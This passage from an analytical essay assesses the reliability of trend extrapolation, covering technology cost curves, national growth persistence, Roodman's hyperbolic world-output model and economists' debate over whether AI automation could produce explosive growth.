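Here $y$ is the unit cost, $t$ is time, $x$ is the total produced so far, and $B$, $m$ and $w$ are constants estimated from the data.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A typical forecast from either rule was off by about 10% after one year, a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and a factor of about 3 after twenty. A rule that combined time with production fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of their final comparison.

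Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with figures for solar modules. Cumulative production grew about 37% a year, and costs fell 23% with each doubling. Together those rates imply that costs fell about 11% a year, the same as a simple time trend gives. The laws disagree only if production growth changes. If cumulative production had grown 17% a year instead, Wright's law would have predicted that costs would fall only 6% a year, while Moore's would still have predicted 11%.

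When effort grows steadily, the data cannot show whether a trend depends on effort or on time. Lafond and colleagues tested Moore's law, which predicts costs from time, and Wright's law, which predicts them from cumulative production, on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

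These data sets have their own selection problem. Researchers included technologies with published figures, and people tend to publish cost curves for products that succeeded. Many of the series are for industrial chemicals and come from a single 1972 book, so they cover the post-war boom and stop before the oil shocks.

### How the margin of error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the margin of error around a cost forecast should be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount $\mu$, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The shocks are permanent, so costs do not return to the old trend line.

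A forecast made $\tau$ years ahead then has two sources of error. New shocks accumulate, which adds $K^2\tau$ to the variance. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only $m$ past yearly changes, and repeats any mistake in that estimate every year, which adds $K^2\tau^2/m$. The total is

$$\text{variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Once the horizon is longer than the record, error in the estimated trend adds more to a forecast's variance than new shocks do. If each yearly shock has variance $K^2$, a 20-year forecast from five yearly changes has a variance of $100K^2$, of which $80K^2$ comes from error in the estimated trend. With 40 yearly changes, the total is $30K^2$.

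Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years to follow bad. The researchers added a parameter $\theta$ for this clustering:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left((1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right)A - 2\theta\right]$$

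Here $A$ is the bracketed term from the simpler formula, $\tau + \tau^2/m$. A value of 0.63 for $\theta$ matched the errors at nearly every horizon, but that value was chosen to fit the same errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a test on fresh data would be.

Their example is the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. The drift was −0.10, $K$ was 0.15, and they had 33 yearly changes. For 2030 the horizon is 17 years, so $A$ is 25.8 and the term in square brackets is 66.2. Multiplying by $0.15^2/1.397$ gives a variance of 1.07, or a standard deviation of 1.03. The central forecast is $0.82 \times e^{-1.7}$, or 15 cents. About 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations, which here means within a factor of 7.9 of that price. The table gives the same calculation for shorter horizons.

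| Years ahead | Central forecast per watt | 95% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.01 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19–1.28 | 6.6 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.29 | 18 |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.18 | 62 |

The forecast for 2030 gives about a 5% chance that modules will cost more than in 2013. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were exporting modules for around 10 cents a watt, or between 7 and 8 cents in 2013 prices. That was far below the central forecast of 27 cents for 2024 and just above the bottom of the forecast range, 6 cents.

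Before testing, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies that had not clearly become cheaper. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out, so the results describe technologies that did improve. Farmer and Lafond also warn that production seems to stray from exponential growth more than costs do. Economic output is a quantity, like production, so their formula may understate the errors in forecasting it.

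Trends in quantities can hold well over short horizons. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test of Moore's law fitted to processors from 1970 to 2014. All the transistor counts for the next four years fell within the predicted range.

### Growth from one decade to the next

National growth rates are much harder to extrapolate than technology costs. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compared growth in output per person across decades for up to 142 countries. The second-to-last column shows how much of the variation in later growth could have been explained by the earlier rate.

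| Decades compared | Correlation | Variation explained | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 0.36 | 13% | 66 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 0.34 | 12% | 108 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.34 | 11% | 142 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.36 | 13% | 142 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0.24 | 6% | 142 |
| 1970s and 2000s | −0.02 | 0% | 142 |

The pattern is called regression to the mean. A country that grows unusually fast has probably had some luck or a temporary advantage, and the next decade need not bring the same. If $g$ is its current growth rate and $\bar g$ is the world average, a good forecast for the next decade is

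$$\bar g + b\,(g - \bar g)$$

Plain extrapolation sets $b$ to 1. Pritchett and Summers found values of about 0.2 to 0.4. If average growth is 2% and $b$ is 0.3, the forecast for a country growing at 8% is 3.8% growth in the next decade.

They also examined 28 episodes in which a country's output per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median length was nine years. Of the 21 episodes that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown, and median growth afterwards was 2.1%, close to the world average. The exceptions were South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991, where growth sped up further.

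The method exaggerates this pattern somewhat. It leaves out mild slowdowns, because growth usually has to change by two or three percentage points before an episode counts as over. The median length also includes seven episodes that had not yet ended. But the decade comparisons don't depend on these definitions, and they show equally little persistence.

In its 2013 forecasts, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected countries' past growth to persist more than it had historically. For each extra percentage point of past growth, it predicted almost half a point of extra future growth, when the historical figure was about a quarter. Its forecast for China, however, was close to the official figures, which show growth of about 6.4% a year per person for 2014–18, compared with the 6.5% it had predicted.

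Over a longer period, regression to the mean was more accurate than extrapolation for China and India, the two countries that Pritchett and Summers were most interested in. Both grew somewhat faster than the regression predicted. If China had kept up its 2000–2010 pace, its output per person would have grown 9.7% a year. The regression predicted 5.0% for 2013–23, and official figures show about 5.6%. For India, extrapolation gave 6.0% and the regression 4.2%, while actual growth was a little under 5%.

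Extrapolation sometimes works for a century. Extending Denmark's growth in income per person from before the First World War, 1.9% a year, gives a figure for 2010 that is only about 1% off. Pritchett and Summers point out that Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave the same answer. The long, steady American trend is similar, and provides little evidence about how long an unusually high growth rate can last.

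### Damped trends

Forecasters can allow for fading growth without a theory of why it fades. In 1985 Everett Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed the damped trend, which continues the recent trend but shrinks it at every step. If $\ell$ is the current level and $b$ now stands for the latest increase per period, the forecast for $h$ periods ahead is

$$\ell + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b$$

where $\phi$ is a damping factor, usually a little below one. Suppose sales stand at 100 and are rising by 5 a year. An ordinary trend reaches 150 after ten years. With $\phi$ at 0.9, the damped forecast reaches 129 and never gets past 145.

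Forecasting competitions, in which organisers withhold the latest data and score every method on the same series, have favoured methods that damp the trend. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports on a contest with 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics. A standard method with an undamped trend had an average error of 13.8%, compared with 13.1% for the same kind of method with no trend and 12.7% for the damped version. The latest trend therefore contains useful information, but projecting it in full can be less accurate than ignoring it.

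The improvement is modest, and the competition's annual forecasts extended at most six years ahead. Damping is a sensible default for a few years ahead, but it can fail badly over a century because it makes forecasts level off even if growth continues. A damped forecast of American output per person made in 1870, with growth of 2% a year and a damping factor of 0.9, would have predicted a total rise of about 20%. Output per person actually rose nearly 17-fold by 2014.

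### Why early data cannot locate the bend

A logistic curve might seem to do better, because the slowdown so far should reveal where the ceiling is. If growth started at a rate $k$ and has since slowed to $g$, the ceiling is

$$L = \frac{y}{1 - g/k}$$

where $y$ is the current level. Early on, $g$ and $k$ are almost equal, and a tiny error in either one changes the answer completely. The table assumes that growth started at 10% a year.

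| Current growth as measured | Implied ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Years until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0% | 10 | 22 |
| 9.5% | 20 | 29 |
| 9.75% | 40 | 37 |
| 10.0% | No ceiling | Never |

Few statistical agencies can measure growth to within half a percentage point when they first publish it. An error of that size could lower an estimated ceiling from 20 times today's level to ten times, or remove the ceiling from the estimate.

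Epidemics provide a real test because they do have a firm ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that nobody can forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still spreading. In their model, people enter lockdown at one rate and leave it at another. Lockdown always slows the epidemic at first, but cases eventually fall only if few enough people leave.

In one example, 0.7% of the people in lockdown leave each day. The doubling time lengthens from under two days to about a month, but cases never start to fall while most people remain uninfected. If only 0.3% left each day, cases would peak after about 87 days. After two weeks, cases would be up 42-fold in the first epidemic and 41-fold in the second, but after 120 days they would be up about 3,600-fold and 430-fold. Growth slows in both epidemics, so a slowdown does not by itself show that a peak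 is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 and estimated only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. That doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, after the data ended. Their test on artificial data is more informative. Even with no noise or gaps in the data, the range of possible outcomes was wide, and adding more data did not always narrow it.

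Other epidemics show the same pattern. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-shaped curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could identify its turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

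### Solar forecasts that were too low

Forecasters who expect growth to slow too early make the opposite mistake from the electricity planners of the 1970s. In 2010 the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2024. The world passed that level around the beginning of 2015 and had roughly 2,200 gigawatts by the end of 2024. For years the agency's main scenarios projected roughly level annual installations, while actual installations doubled about every three years.

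Extending the exponential would not have worked either. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if its growth trend continued, while an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar supplying 16% of electricity by 2050. By 2024 solar supplied about 7% of electricity, but only 1–3% of all energy, depending on how one counts. The agency's figure for 2050 now looks too low, but solar will not reach 20% of energy consumption by 2027.

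Cost forecasts for clean energy have also been too high. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. Both approaches tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the agency's main projections since 1994 with outcomes up to 2021, although its figures for separate power sources start later. An unbiased forecaster would overestimate about half the time.

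| US series | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9% | 81% |
| Electricity sales | 7% | 71% |
| Coal-fired generation | 49% | 98% |
| Nuclear generation | 4% | 63% |
| Wind generation | 29% | 16% |
| Solar generation | 46% | 20% |

The percentage error for solar is large partly because solar output was small. The absolute error averaged 38 billion kilowatt-hours, compared with 513 billion for coal. EIA's main projections also show what would happen if current laws stayed in force and tax credits ended on schedule. Congress repeatedly extended the credits for wind and solar, so the projections were bound to come out too low. Anyone who used them as predictions was assuming that policy would not change.

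The latest review, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (February 2026), finds the same biases. Actual energy use has stayed roughly flat since the mid-2000s, below what successive editions projected. Coal declined faster than expected, and wind and solar grew faster. Natural gas production in some years exceeded even the scenario that assumed unusually abundant supplies. The review attributes the errors to new efficiency rules, slower economic growth and shale drilling, among other causes. Using the same model, the agency overestimated coal and total energy use but underestimated wind and solar power and oil and gas production, so its record does not support a general rule that growth forecasts come out too high.

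### Applying these results to AI

A steady trend in the cost of an AI technology deserves considerable weight in forecasts for the next few years. A forecaster who rejected every exponential would have done badly on most of the technologies in these data sets. But forecast errors grow quickly for AI because its records are short and it improves fast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger random shocks. The size of the shocks, $K$, was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the annual logarithmic rate of improvement.

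For a technology whose cost has fallen by about 40% a year for ten years, that relationship gives a $K$ of 0.4. The simpler formula, without clustering, then gives an expected 12-fold fall over five years, where one standard deviation is a factor of 3. Over 20 years, one standard deviation is a factor of 22. A five-year forecast can therefore be useful for planning, but a 20-year forecast from the same data is too uncertain to show much beyond the direction of change.

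The growth data suggest that if AI did make one country grow extremely fast, the boom would probably fade within a decade or two. The boom could still be large, because nine years of growth at 30% a year would multiply output by more than ten.

Regression to the mean is also weaker evidence about the start of explosive growth than it may seem. Pritchett and Summers measured how countries' growth rates move relative to a world average, but that average can change. It rose greatly over the past few centuries, even though individual booms faded. Their comparisons don't test the claim that AI will raise growth everywhere, because that claim is about the average.

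No economy in these data sets had reproducible labour, that is, workers that firms could build as they build machines. In all 142 countries, the workforce could grow only through births, migration and more people taking jobs. Some booms faded because labour became scarce or because a country had finished copying foreign technology, and AI might weaken both limits. Others ended in debt crises or political upheaval, which cheap artificial workers would not prevent. The regressions combine all these cases, so a forecaster cannot use them to estimate how much of the usual slowdown would remain with AI.

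## Curves fitted to thousands of years of world output

Growth records that begin in 1950 provide little evidence of how the world's average growth rate changes, because most of its rise came earlier. Several researchers have therefore fitted curves to estimates of population or output that go back 10,000 years or more. Of the models in the debate about explosive growth, these curves most resemble the 1960 doomsday formula. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) develops the most careful of them, which puts the median date for infinite world output at 2047.

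### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the population hyperbola a better explanation than the coalitions of the 1960 paper. A new idea, such as a better plough, costs no more to discover when a million people use it than when a thousand do. If everyone has the same small chance of discovering something useful, a larger population improves its technology faster. Let $A$ be the level of technology, $P$ the population and $c$ a constant:

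$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,P$$

For most of history nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so Kremer treated income per person as fixed. Better technology then led to more people instead of richer ones. Because the amount of land is also fixed, each extra worker adds less than the last, and output is $A\,P^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below one. Income per person stays constant only if population grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology, which gives

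$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{c}{1-\alpha}\,P$$

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. Using estimates from a million years ago up to 1960, Kremer found that growth rose with population to the power 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

He also looked at five regions that had little or no contact with one another for thousands of years, ranging from the Old World to Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Davidson reports that their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120. But population may not be the reason, since Eurasia also started with better plants and animals for farming than Australia.

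The economist Robin Hanson took a different approach in 2000. He treated two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials:

$$Y = c_1e^{g_1t} + c_2e^{g_2t} + c_3e^{g_3t}$$

Each term grows at its own constant rate $g$. Growth speeds up when a fast-growing term, too small to notice at first, overtakes the others. In Hanson's account, the terms correspond to hunting, farming and industry, and the doubling time fell from roughly 250,000 years to about 900 years and then to 15 years or less.

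If no new term is added, this sum eventually grows at the rate of its fastest term. Hanson forecast another acceleration by assuming that a further term will appear and resemble the previous ones. On that basis, he suggested that the next doubling time would be days or weeks. The forecast relies on only two earlier transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, so it is a very uncertain guide to the size of a third.

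### Roodman's equation

Roodman, who worked for the same funder as Davidson, returned to a single smooth curve but allowed for chance. His equation for gross world product $Y$ is

$$dY = \left(s\,Y^{1+B} + \delta\,Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y\cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

The first term is growth from reinvested output, and $B$ determines how strongly the growth rate rises with output. Growth is exponential if $B$ is zero and hyperbolic if $B$ is positive. The constant $\delta$ is negative and represents loss and decay. The last term adds a random shock, $dW$, at every moment, with $\sigma$ setting its size.

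A shock changes output and so changes all later growth. A plague can delay industrialisation by centuries, and an early invention can bring it forward. In one set of 20 simulated histories that started in 10,000 BCE, growth exploded by 3000 BCE in one history and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others.

The acceleration has a basis in standard growth theory. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plainer account of the same work, Roodman illustrates it with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, every input grows by the amount of output. In the first generation, every input doubles to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, every input rises by 4 to 6, and output reaches 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would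 have doubled each generation.

Most growth models avoid this outcome by assuming that the workforce and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman objects that these models produce steady growth only because economists assume it. He has a point about theory, but American growth has in fact been steady since 1870, and a model that cannot reproduce that has a problem too.

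Roodman fitted the equation to 35 estimates of world output, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 prices. His preferred value of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. When the model starts from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and its probability of no explosion ever occurring is about 1 in $10^{69}$. Davidson used the same model to forecast the first year of 30% growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2034 and 2065.

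The probability of 1 in $10^{69}$ assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct, and the forecast is most likely to fail because that assumption is false. The margin of 5.5 years around the doomsday date forecast in 1960 leaves out the same risk. The date the equation predicts also depends on the data used to fit it.

| Data | Estimate of $B$ | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
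| The same, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |
| Output per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 2028 |

Roodman only mildly prefers the first row. He uses data from every tenth year because annual figures include short booms and slumps that reverse themselves, which could bias $B$ downwards. He also considers the equation less suited to population or output per person. Even so, output is population multiplied by output per person, so it is awkward that the dates for those two are nearly 150 years apart.

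### The date against actual growth

The growth rate gave an early sign that the 1960 formula was failing, and it can test this one too. Without shocks or decay, an economy growing at a rate $g$ reaches infinity after

$$T = \frac{1}{B\,g}$$

years. In 2019 the median date was 28 years away, which with $B$ at 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5% a year. World output actually grew by 2.9% that year and by about 3.5% a year from 2010 to 2019. Starting from 2.9%, the same formula puts infinity in about 2081.

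This is an approximation, but the full model has the same problem. Putting Roodman's estimates of $s$ and $B$ into the growth term gives 7.1% for 2019, and most of the difference from 6.5% comes from the random shocks. The next table repeats that calculation for earlier periods. Both columns use continuous compounding, so the rates are slightly lower than ordinary annual ones.

| Period | Growth rate from the equation, at the start | Actual average growth |
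|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

World population departed from its formula in the same way. Since the 1980s, output has grown more slowly than the fitted curve requires, and the gap was widest in the 2010s.

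The 1960 formula had a fixed date, so its failure eventually became obvious. Roodman's forecast restarts from the latest level of output, so its date can move. Using data only up to 2000, he got a median explosion date of 2031, which was 31 years away. Using data up to 2019, he got 2047, which was still 28 years away. With a different set of ancient estimates, the data up to 2000 gave a median date of 2022, which has already passed.

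The fit did not include the years since 2019, so they are a fairer test, though a short one. On the simplified path to 2047, world output would have risen by about 55% between 2019 and 2025. It actually rose by about 20%, and the pandemic explains only a small part of the shortfall.

Roodman tested the model more rigorously. At each date he fitted it only to earlier data, simulated many possible futures and checked where the next actual figure fell among them. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the simulated range, in no particular order. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, and the four figures since 1990 were all low in the range.

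In Roodman's preferred fit, a formal test for an even spread of errors found no problem, though he suspects that 35 observations may be too few to reveal one. A test for runs of similar errors rejected the model (p = 0.007). The curve seems to fit 12,000 years so well partly because growth was faster than it predicts in the nineteenth century and slower recently, and these errors roughly cancel out. The recent errors matter most for a forecast of the next few decades.

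### Instability instead of a date

Roodman reads an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model left out has become important, not as a prediction that the economy will explode in 2047. Inventions take time to spread, for instance, and an economy that advances in finite steps never reaches infinity, though it can still become enormous.

Natural resources are another omission. In one simulation, Roodman added a slowly renewing stock of them that production uses up. The economy took off about 1,000 years earlier than before, but then resources collapsed and output fell to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, because people, unlike his simulated economy, would change their behaviour as resources ran short.

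He concludes that "realistic models of long-term development are unstable". Output might spike, plunge, or do one and then the other, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a spike. This conclusion is much more modest than a date with a standard error of eight years, and the evidence supports it better. It is also much harder to test, because almost any large change in growth would fit it.

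### Guesswork and jumps

Much of the ancient data is informed guesswork. Roodman takes most of his population figures before 1500 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other historians' totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but historians have copied and adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. A research database that Roodman uses puts the uncertainty at about 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700.

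The income figures are weaker still. Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. He fills gaps for many later dates before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly after the Black Death, when historians think survivors in Europe became richer.

He gave the oldest figures a third of the weight of modern ones. When he lowered all the estimates in line with their uncertainty, the explosion date moved to 2050, and when he raised them, it moved to 2043. This is reassuring about errors that all run in the same direction, but it doesn't show what would happen if the estimates were too high for some centuries and too low for others. Such errors could hide a jump or create one.

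The main source of growth in the series also changes. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, output in Roodman's data grew about 250-fold, as population grew 150-fold and income per person rose only about 60%. From 1700 to 2019, population grew 13-fold and income per person 15-fold. For most of its length, the output curve mainly reflects population growth, so it adds little independent evidence to the 1960 formula.

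Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, doubts that one smooth process produced the historical record of growth. He gathered archaeological evidence from radiocarbon dating that population growth sped up distinctly in several regions when farming arrived. Hanson's three exponentials might describe such a history, but so might three S-curves. Among the alternatives, Garfinkel favours a messier one, in which growth in each era follows no clear pattern below a rough upper limit.

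Roodman replied in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to output, which means a $B$ of 1. Output eventually reaches infinity for any $B$ above zero. He added that every curve fits if nobody specifies what the errors should look like, so a claim that jumps fit better needs a statistical model behind it. Another commenter noted that three exponentials have more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, which makes a good fit less impressive.

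These are fair demands, but Roodman's own tests support Garfinkel's view of the industrial revolution, and Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned Davidson's report, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

Separate jumps wouldn't rule out explosive growth, as Hanson's forecast shows, but there would no longer be a smooth hyperbola from which to calculate when growth should reach 30%, and two or three past jumps wouldn't establish whether another will come. In the same discussion, Roodman argues that even a little confidence in the hyperbolic model should raise the odds of extreme outcomes, because the model makes the expected value of future output infinite. But any probability above zero makes the expected value infinite, so the argument can't be used to tell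 a good model from a poor one.

### Ratios or differences

Davidson draws a simpler lesson from the same data. The growth rate of world output has already risen tenfold twice, to 0.3% a year around 1400 and to 3% shortly after 1900, so he thinks nobody should dismiss a third tenfold rise, to 30%, as unprecedented.

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks the ratios mislead because they depend on the starting point. If early growth was 0.3%, it has since risen tenfold. If it was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite, which would make growth of any size look possible. In every case, growth has risen by about three percentage points. In Jones's view, history shows that a rise of three points is possible but provides no precedent for a rise of nearly 30.

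He also notes that at 30% a year, incomes would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, whereas average income in the United States today is only about 100 times the minimum for survival. Such growth would require people to build new infrastructure, scrap the old and overcome the resistance of everyone who owned or operated it.

Davidson answers with two imaginary economists in 1600. One notes that growth has risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and says it might do so again. The other replies that growth has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would be absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. The second economist would have been wrong. To stop anyone choosing a starting rate near zero, Davidson proposes counting only rates that lasted for several consecutive doublings of output.

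That rule helps, but the middle step barely satisfies it. In Roodman's data, output grew by about 0.3% a year from 1400 to 1820, which amounts to slightly less than two doublings. The earlier step depends on the least reliable figures, and both older rates mostly measure population growth, while Jones is asking about income per person. Davidson's example shows that a rule based on differences would have failed before, but two tenfold rises are too few to establish that ratios are a better guide.

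The two disagree less about how long fast growth might last. Jones calculates that a century at 30% would multiply incomes by about 250 billion, which he considers practically infinite. He finds a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible. Davidson agrees that 30% growth becomes less likely the longer it has to last, although he thinks an economy of AI systems and robots might sustain it for longer than human consumption could.

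### Restoring the loop

Davidson accepts that the long-run curves fail after 1900, because higher output had stopped leading to more people after the demographic transition. Industrial machines didn't make up for this, because a steam engine could do the work of many labourers but couldn't invent anything. Extra output therefore no longer produced extra inventors as reliably as before.

AI that could do research would change this. Davidson imagines machines that can do any job for less than a human worker costs. Total labour is then the number of human workers plus the number of AI workers, $R$, and firms can build AI workers out of output as they build other machines:

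$$\frac{dR}{dt} = s\,Y - \delta\,R$$

Here $s$ is the share of output that firms spend on building them, and $\delta$ is the fraction that wears out each year. This completes Kremer's loop, with factories rather than families supplying the workers. Davidson therefore claims that the old hyperbolic models deserve considerable trust if AI can replace human workers, and none otherwise.

This reply avoids the strongest objection to the 1960 formula because it identifies the link that failed and what could restore it. But it explains the slowdown in hindsight, which is much easier than predicting it, and the timing is only roughly right, since family size in the leading economies was falling long before growth in world output peaked in the 1960s. Davidson can point out that world population growth was still speeding up until then, and that poorer countries were catching up.

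Davidson's argument works only if the loop caused the earlier acceleration. Most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasise a single shift around the industrial revolution. If they are right, closing the loop again might raise growth much less than Davidson expects. Kremer's comparison of five regions supports the loop, but Roodman's difficulty fitting the nineteenth century is evidence for a single shift.

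The case for AI-driven explosive growth also requires that falling birth rates were what ended the acceleration. If growth levelled off because discoveries became much harder to make, large numbers of artificial researchers would face the same difficulty. Davidson thinks birth rates are the better explanation, because in several growth models a population that kept growing with output would have more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But he remains uncertain, and his conclusion depends on those models being right.

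The AI systems would have to take over a very wide range of work, including making goods, doing research and putting new technology into use. The economy would also have to keep turning its output into more AI systems, which requires chips, electricity and permission to use them. The historical data provide no evidence about either condition, because no past economy could manufacture workers.

Someone who accepts Davidson's argument still can't use the old curve to date an explosion, and has no more reason to expect one in 2047 than in 2035 or 2090. Roodman's $B$ of 0.55 reflects how quickly past societies turned output into people, and people into ideas, over generations. The feedback loop with AI could be stronger if factories build AI workers far faster than families raise children, or weaker if a shortage of materials holds production back.

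In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, far from Roodman's near-certainty. He estimated a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a chance of more than a third that explosive growth would follow if it did.

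## Growth theory: replacing workers with machines

A curve fitted to past output predicts future growth only if the old pattern continues. Economists' growth models instead calculate the growth rate from assumptions about how an economy produces goods. A forecaster can change one of those assumptions, such as how much work requires people, and see how growth changes.

### Why adding machines stops working

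The standard model combines three inputs. If $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology, then

$$Y = A\,K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$$

The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. With labour fixed, doubling capital raises output by only 23%, and doubling output takes ten times as much capital. Davidson explains that a fixed workforce is eventually fully occupied running the machines it already has.

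Capital grows when investment exceeds wear and tear. If firms invest a share $s$ of output and a fraction $\delta$ of capital wears out each year, then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = s\,Y - \delta K$$

Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital each year, and has annual output equal to a third of its capital. Its capital grows by 3.3% in the first year (a third of 25%, minus 5%). If the workforce and technology stay the same, output grows by 1% that year and more slowly every year after. Growth stops once output has risen by about a quarter. Capital is then worth five times annual output, so replacing worn-out machines uses up all the investment.

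Long-run growth in this model therefore comes from more workers and better technology. Davidson found that most of the projections to 2100 he examined take both as inputs, typically using UN population forecasts and a constant rate of technical progress. Such projections can't test whether growth will stay steady, because the modeller has assumed that it will.

### Machines that do all the work

Now suppose machines can do every job. No fixed input holds production back, so twice as many machines produce twice as much:

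$$Y = b\,K, \qquad g = s\,b - \delta$$

Here $b$ is the output from each unit of capital and $g$ is the growth rate. With the same numbers as before, full automation alone makes growth permanent, but at 3.3% a year it isn't explosive. For growth to reach 30%, $b$ would have to rise from a third to 1.4, about four times its starting value. Higher investment alone couldn't raise growth to 30%, since even an economy that invested all its output would grow by only 28%.

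Cheap artificial workers might raise $b$ that much, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show. They keep the standard formula but let firms buy AI workers at a cost of $c$ dollars each. With no technical progress at all, and with American figures for capital and the workforce, growth exceeds 30% a year if

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

At a saving rate of 20%, the threshold is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the actual cost at about $15,000 too, the price of enough computing hardware to match one estimate of what a human brain computes. In such an economy, a dollar of capital yields about $1.50 of output a year, so their calculation implies the roughly fourfold rise in $b$.

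The result has almost no margin for error, however. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that an AI worker costing $50,000 would bring growth of about 13%, and one costing $150,000 about 6%. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain. It also assumes that depreciation is far below 30% a year, which is doubtful for AI chips that companies replace after five or six years. On the other hand, the calculation may underestimate growth because it holds hardware prices constant, although computing keeps getting cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

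### Technology that improves as output grows

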